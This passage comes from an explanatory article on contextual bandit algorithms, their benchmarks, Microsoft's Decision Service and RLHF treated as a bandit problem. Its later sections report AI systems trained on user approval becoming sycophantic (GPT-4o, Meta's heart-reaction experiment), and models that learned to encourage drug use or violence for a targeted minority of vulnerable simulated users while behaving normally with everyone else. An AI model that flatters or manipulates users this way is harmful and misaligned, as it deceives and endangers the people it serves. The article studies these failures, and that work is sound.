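Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of calls is 1/μ = √(KT/ln N), about 850 in the example. Each call adds at most one policy, so no more than about 850 of the million policies have any weight. A larger class requires a larger μ and therefore fewer calls, about 470 for the portal with 10²⁰ policies.

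Solving the problem afresh in every round would still take hundreds of millions of calls, so the algorithm updates its weights only after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or 20 times in a million rounds. Each update needs about √2 times as many calls as the one before, so the last few account for most of the total, which is of order √(KT/ln N). With the paper's constants and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is roughly 13,000 calls, or one for every 77 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, any weights that satisfy the exploration constraint must be spread over about √(KT/ln N) policies. An algorithm that adds one policy per call therefore cannot do much better.

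### The test on RCV1

The number of calls does not measure how much computation each call takes. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, point out that finding the best policy on arbitrary data is intractable even for simple policy classes, so real implementations use approximate methods. The 2014 algorithm must also store its entire history. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran their experiment with a simplified version called Online Cover, to which the regret theorem does not apply. It keeps a fixed number of equally weighted policies and updates them after each round without revisiting old data.

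The test used RCV1, a collection of labelled news documents. The learner predicted whether each of 781,265 documents belonged to one category, and received feedback only on whether its prediction was right. The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings and measured its error rate over the whole run.

| Algorithm | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning with all labels | 0.051 | 5.3 seconds |
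| Online Cover | 0.053 | 12 seconds |
| Bagging (16 policies trained on random resamples) | 0.059 | 275 seconds |
| Explore-first (random choices, then none) | 0.081 | 2.6 seconds |
| LinUCB, features reduced from 47,152 to 1,000 | 0.128 | 59 hours |
| ε-greedy | 0.148 | 17 seconds |

The algorithms used doubly robust estimation, from Dudik, Langford and Li (2011), *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. This method uses a model to predict the reward for every action, then corrects the chosen action's prediction by its error divided by the propensity. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased, and the estimate varies less when the model is good.

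Online Cover came close to the error of supervised learning in little more than twice the time. But it did best with a single policy, so the result doesn't show that a diverse set of policies helped. With one policy, Online Cover essentially follows that policy and occasionally chooses at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. For two actions, the settings in the paper's appendix imply about 125 random choices in the entire run, compared with about 78,000 for the ε-greedy baseline, which explored with a fixed probability of 0.1. Much of the gap between them probably comes from how little Online Cover explored. The task was also easy to explore, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, even though the algorithms treated the other answer's reward as unknown.

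### The bake-off

Four years later, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) published a much larger comparison, *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*. They turned 533 labelled datasets into bandit problems by hiding the outcome of every action except the chosen one, and ran all the algorithms in Vowpal Wabbit with linear models. For each pair of algorithms, they counted the datasets on which the first was significantly better and subtracted the number on which it was significantly worse.

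With settings fixed in advance, RegCB, which extends LinUCB's optimism to other kinds of reward model, performed best on 330 held-out datasets. A greedy method that always picks the action with the best predicted outcome and never explores on purpose came close behind, losing to RegCB by a net 7 datasets. The greedy method beat Cover-NU, a version of Online Cover without uniform exploration, by a net 10 datasets and ε-greedy by 54.

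Bietti and colleagues suggest that greedy does well because contexts vary. If visitors differ in many ways, different actions look best for different visitors, so the learner tries them all without deliberately exploring. The portal with only two kinds of visitor lacked this variety.

The datasets also suited greedy methods. Of the 525 in the main group, 404 have only two actions, so a learner whose first choice fails has just one alternative. On the 89 held-out datasets with at least three actions, Cover-NU beat greedy by a net 6 datasets. When the researchers tuned every setting separately for each dataset, Cover-NU came first, beating greedy by 93 and RegCB by 37, though it also had the most settings to tune. Recording a right answer as a loss of −1 and a wrong one as 0, instead of 0 and 1, also significantly improved greedy on 136 datasets and harmed it on 42.

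Less exploration also makes the logs less useful for evaluating other policies. Bietti and colleagues used each algorithm's log to estimate how well choosing actions uniformly at random would have done. The log from ε-greedy gave good estimates. The logs from greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU gave poor ones because they contain little or no data on many actions. A company that wants to test new policies offline may therefore need some uniform exploration, even though it hurts performance in the short run.

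### Replacing the oracle with regression

RegCB's regret can grow in proportion to T in the worst case. Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm, SquareCB, fixes this while still using regression, which means predicting a reward and is usually much easier than finding the best policy. In each round, SquareCB predicts every action's reward. It gives each action other than the best-looking one a probability of

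1/(K + γ × gap)

where the gap is how much worse the action's predicted reward is. The best-looking action gets the remaining probability. In the worked example, with constants set to 1, γ is about 850. An action that looks 0.1 worse than the best then has a probability of about 1 per cent, and one that looks 0.001 worse has about 9 per cent.

SquareCB achieves the optimal rate and allows contexts to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. It needs no stored history if its regression method needs none. But like LinUCB, it assumes realizability, and it also needs a regression method that predicts well on any sequence of data. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) note in *Bypassing the Monster* that efficient methods of this kind exist only for particular model classes.

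Simchi-Levi and Xu's own algorithm, FALCON, uses SquareCB's probability formula with ordinary least-squares regression on stored data. It refits the model only when an epoch ends, about 20 times in a million rounds, or about 5 times if it knows T in advance. Under the formula, 1/p equals K + γ × gap, which has the same form as the 2014 algorithm's variance limit, 2K + R(π)/(cμ). They prove that, under realizability, the formula automatically meets conditions like the 2014 algorithm's two constraints, so FALCON does not need to search for weights. Unlike SquareCB, FALCON requires contexts to be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

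Both regret bounds grow with √K, which is a problem when there are thousands of actions. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) generalizes FALCON to large sets of actions. Its algorithm, OE2D, has regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms and the size of the model class, if rewards in each context are a weighted sum of d features of the action. This holds however many actions there are, and OE2D still refits only about log T times. The proof also bounds regret separately for each context, whereas earlier analyses averaged over contexts.

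| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Supervised routine | Calls in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized UCB (2011) | Fixed distribution | Best-policy search | 10³⁰ |
| ILOVETOCONBANDITS (2014) | Fixed distribution | Best-policy search | 850 |
| SquareCB (2020) | Realizability | Online regression | 1,000,000 small updates |
| FALCON (2020) | Fixed distribution, realizability | Offline regression | 20 |
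| OE2D (2026) | Fixed distribution, realizability | Offline regression | 20 |

(The counts ignore constants and, for the first two, logarithms.)

Unlike the 2014 algorithm, the regression methods rely on an accurate reward model. A rule that chooses stories by age group can work very well even if no function in the model class predicts click rates correctly. The 2014 algorithm does nearly as well as the best such rule if its oracle can find it. SquareCB's guarantee weakens gradually as the model's error grows. Qin and Zhang prove similar results for OE2D when the model is slightly wrong, when an adversary corrupts some of the rewards, or when the mix of contexts changes over time. If no context ever becomes more than twice as common as in some reference distribution, their regret bound is about 2.8 times as large.

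## Clicks, ratings and other human reactions as reward

People react only to what they see, so a system that learns from clicks or ratings has to randomize some choices, record the probability of each choice, and correct for how its choices shaped the data. Otherwise it can get stuck, like the portal that never showed finance stories in New York.

Reactions also carry information that hired experts lack. In a 2017 article for Microsoft Research, Agarwal and Langford describe a health app that recommends exercises. The best exercise may depend on how well the user slept or how stressful the commute was. The user's response, which the app gets for free, reflects such factors.

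### Why Langford gave up the long run

In a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast, Langford said that supervised learning takes its information from people's expertise, while reinforcement learning takes it from the world. He imagined a keyboard that understands its owner better with every use.

As a graduate student, Langford had worked on Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action brings a reward and also changes the state of the world. The algorithms with guarantees needed more experience as the number of states grew. A camera with a million pixels can produce at least 2^1,000,000 different images, so a learner never sees the same one twice. Langford concluded that even a breakthrough he had been part of would never be useful, and around 2007 he turned to contextual bandits. He stopped trying to handle rewards that depend on a long series of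 actions, but required that algorithms cope with any number of possible observations, as supervised learning does.

Contextual bandits avoid the problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions led to a later outcome. Langford illustrated this problem with a ten-step task. Going left gives a small reward at once and nothing afterwards, while going right gives a large reward only if every later move is correct. Many algorithms learn to go left. With two options per step, random play finds the right sequence about once in 1,000 attempts, or about once in a billion if the task has 30 steps. In his post *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, Langford writes that natural problems can make all standard reinforcement learning algorithms "fail catastrophically", whereas contextual bandit problems can be solved much like supervised ones.

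The simplification works only if an action doesn't influence the next context. Agarwal and Langford argue that this can hold for recommendations, where the choice shown to one user doesn't affect the next user. By 2019 Langford was working on long sequences again, using models in which a small set of hidden states generates the observations.

### The Decision Service and MSN

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe the Decision Service, which Langford and others at Microsoft built to run contextual bandits on live traffic. It works in a loop:

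1. Explore: choose an action with some randomness, and record the context, action and propensity at that moment.
2. Log: wait a fixed time for the reward, then attach it to the record.
3. Learn: update the policy from the completed records.
4. Deploy: send the new policy to the application.

On MSN, Microsoft's news site, the service waited 10 minutes for a click and sent out a new policy every 5 minutes. It chose articles uniformly at random in 33 per cent of decisions.

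The designers wanted to prevent failures caused by bias from the system's own choices, incorrect data, changes in the environment, and weak monitoring. Many of the problems are mundane. For example, when MSN's editors lock a story in place, a typical system logs their story with the propensity of the story the algorithm chose. Clickbait gets its clicks quickly, so a learner that updates as clicks arrive favours it for a while. The system prevents this by waiting a fixed time before it learns from each choice.

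To measure the damage such faults do, the researchers added them to a day of MSN data and compared each policy's estimated performance in training with its performance on separate test data. With correct data, the two were within 5 per cent of each other.

| Fault in the training data | Training and test results differ by a factor of |
|---|---|
| The chosen action appears among the features | 8.7 |
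| Overrides give 10% of choices the wrong propensity | 3.0 |
| Demographic features are missing | 2.4 |
| Clicks on two popular articles arrive early | 1.3 |
| Browsing history is wrong in 20% of records | 1.2 |

Policies also became outdated quickly. A policy trained on a single day's data achieved 73 per cent of a freshly trained policy's click rate the next day and 46 per cent the day after that.

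Before adopting the service, MSN compared it with the editors' ordering in an A/B test, which splits live traffic at random between two versions. Over two weeks, the click-through rate rose by more than 25 per cent on the Slate, one segment of the home page. Agarwal and Langford report a 26 per cent gain and link it to the deployment in January 2016. Rafah Hosn, the program manager, gave the same figure in the podcast. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues date their daily results to December 2015, so that figure probably comes from the test before the launch.

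The gain on the Panel, a segment with ten times the Slate's traffic, was 5.3 per cent. If both segments started with the same click rate, the combined gain would be about 7 per cent. Visits per user and average visit length held steady or improved, so the extra clicks don't seem to have put readers off, at least during the test.

These gains are not comparable with those in the Yahoo experiment, because MSN's baseline was a human ranking and Yahoo's was an algorithm that used no features. The result at TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for advertisements, is more comparable with Yahoo's. The service earned 18 per cent more revenue there than a similar ε-greedy algorithm that ignored context.

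Microsoft later sold the technology as Azure Personalizer. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, customers have been unable to create new resources since 20 September 2023, and the company set 1 October 2026 as the service's retirement date.

### Replies as actions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. In contextual bandit terms, the prompt is the context, the whole reply is the action, and a rating is the reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) sets up the problem this way, with prompts drawn independently from one distribution.

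RLHF was invented by researchers other than Langford. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces learning from human preferences with deep networks to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Before large language models, machine translation researchers treated a whole translated sentence as one action and trained systems on users' feedback on it. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) finds no marked algorithmic difference between that work and RLHF.

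The fit is loose in several places. RLHF usually asks people which of two replies they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model converts such comparisons into rewards by assuming that

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A reply with reward 0.9 then beats one with reward 0.7 in 55 per cent of comparisons. That percentage depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so comparisons can't show whether both replies were good or both were bad.

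People also don't judge every reply during training. Developers fit a reward model to the judgements they have and use its score as the reward. Since the reward model can score any reply, the feedback is no longer partial. But each score is an estimate, and for replies unlike those people have judged, it may be as wrong as the portal's prediction about finance in New York.

The number of actions is also enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^470 replies of 100 pieces, nearly all of them gibberish. Uniform exploration is useless here, so RLHF samples replies from the language model itself and usually penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point. In a conversation, the next prompt depends on the last reply, so the contexts are not independent draws.

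Li, Qian and colleagues use the mapping to design an algorithm for a deployed model that shows users two replies at a time. The algorithm discards replies that are clearly worse than another candidate, then shows the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty much as LinUCB does, and it too assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Regret, averaged over the two replies, is of order d√(κT). The factor κ is about 5 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but about 22,000 if they can differ by 10, because when one reply almost always wins, users' choices give little information about how much higher its reward is.

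The researchers' experiment used 4,096 features from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With that many features, κ at 5 and constants set to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until T passes 80 million, so it guarantees nothing useful at ordinary scales. The practical gain was in speed. Using 6,400 comparisons chosen for their uncertainty, the method trained a reward model that predicted preferences with 70.4 per cent accuracy in 1,489 seconds. Random selection with standard fitting reached 69.5 per cent in 4,876 seconds.

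### When approval and benefit differ

Regret measures a shortfall in the recorded reward, whatever that reward represents. Suppose users give flattering replies an average rating of 0.9 and accurate ones 0.7. After a million rounds, a learner that always flatters would have zero regret and one that is always accurate would have a regret of 200,000, so a more efficient algorithm would learn to flatter sooner.

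Similarly, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because standard evaluations looked good and users in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, four days after the rollout started. It believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

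An experiment at Meta gives cleaner evidence, because the versions of the model differed only in how much weight training gave to user approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would add a "Love" reaction to a reply. About 0.1 per cent of replies receive one. In a live test, a small weight on predicted Love reactions raised their actual rate by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

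The replies also became more bubbly. Too much training on hearts led to repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often add a heart when closing a conversation. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely reward them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of preference labels that reward affirmation.

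The framework accepts any number as the reward, so a defender can argue that the fault lies with the designer who chose hearts or thumbs. The Decision Service lets designers test a different reward on old data if the log contains the relevant outcome. But outcomes that better reflect how much a user benefits tend to arrive late and depend on many replies. Han and colleagues note that long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to model. Using them brings back the credit assignment problem Langford had set aside. Designers can also combine several rewards, as Meta did with hearts, helpfulness and safety, but then they have to decide how much each should count.

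### Inferring a hidden reward

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), Xie, Langford and colleagues drop the requirement that the learner observe a reward. After each action, the learner receives only a reaction, such as a gesture or a brain signal, that reflects a hidden reward of 0 or 1. It has to learn a good policy and, at the same time, a decoder that guesses the reward from the reaction.

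Simply maximizing the decoded reward fails, because a decoder that counts every reaction as a success gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues instead maximize how far a policy's decoded reward exceeds that of random choice. Under their assumptions, this difference equals

(V(policy) − V(random)) × D

where V is the true average reward and D is how much higher the decoder scores reactions to successes than reactions to failures.

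The method needs three assumptions. Reactions must contain information about the reward. Given the reward, they must not depend on the context or the action. Random actions must usually fail, because otherwise the learner could settle on the worst policy and a reversed decoder, a pair that makes both factors negative and their product positive. With ten actions, one of them right, a perfect policy and decoder score 0.9 and the reversed pair scores 0.1. With two actions, both pairs score 0.5, so the learner can't tell them apart.

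In the main experiment, the learner had to name handwritten digits. After each answer it received a picture of a one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong, but it was not told which picture meant success. After 60,000 examples, it named 82.2 per cent of digits correctly, averaged over 16 runs. A contextual bandit learner that observed the true reward reached 85.6 per cent, and supervised learning reached 90.6 per cent. The task suited the method because the two kinds of picture were easy to tell apart and depended only on the reward.

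*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows a person's reaction to depend on the action as well as the reward, and *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) allows different users to express the same satisfaction differently. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), extends the approach to conversations in which the user reacts only at the end. Its regret is of order T^(3/4), where T is the number of conversations. With constants set to 1, that is about 32,000 for a million conversations, compared with 1,000 for a √T rate. The designer also has to assign a value to dead ends where every action leads to the same result.

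These methods don't remove the problem of flattery. Zhang and colleagues assume that, given the user, the final state of the conversation and the hidden reward, the reaction doesn't depend on the last action. If two replies are equally useful but the flattering one gets more thumbs-up, that assumption is false. A decoder that treats a thumbs-up as success will favour flattery, just as a system trained directly on ratings would. Interaction-Grounded Learning is useful when nobody knows what a reaction means, but it can't distinguish replies that help people from replies that only please them if people react to both in the same way.

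### When actions change people

The assumption that actions don't affect later contexts is also doubtful when the same people keep coming back. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave after the first recommendation they dislike. One category pleases the first type 95 per cent of the time and the second type 10 per cent. A second category pleases them 79 and 81 per cent of the time, respectively. A one-step learner that can't tell the types apart picks the second category, because it pleases 80 per cent of newcomers. Users then enjoy 4.01 recommendations on average. Always recommending the first category loses most of the second type at once but keeps the first type for so long that the average is 9.55.

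One-step learning can also be a safeguard. Suppose a series of angry political stories would make a reader click more next month. If a learner is rewarded only for the current click, its reward doesn't favor planning such a change. It may still cause the change as a side effect if angry stories also get more clicks today.

The safeguard is also easy to undo. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changes to the training process can reveal it. An A/B test could do this. If a company keeps whichever policy gets more clicks over two weeks, a policy that changes readers' habits in the first week can gain clicks in the second, even though each policy was trained one click at a time.

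Models can learn some kinds of manipulation without optimizing for long-term reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In two of their four settings, each conversation had a single turn, as in a contextual bandit. The models still learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted to hear it, and to agree with extreme political views. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. The same ability to match actions to contexts makes a news portal useful. Because the users were simulated and the researchers made the vulnerable ones easy to identify, the result shows that training can produce this behavior but doesn't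 measure how often it happens in practice.

A longer horizon would let a learner account for delayed harm, but it would also encourage influence that raises later rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) concludes that choosing the horizon can reduce unwanted influence but not eliminate it. It compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change, and finds that each one either permits influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious.
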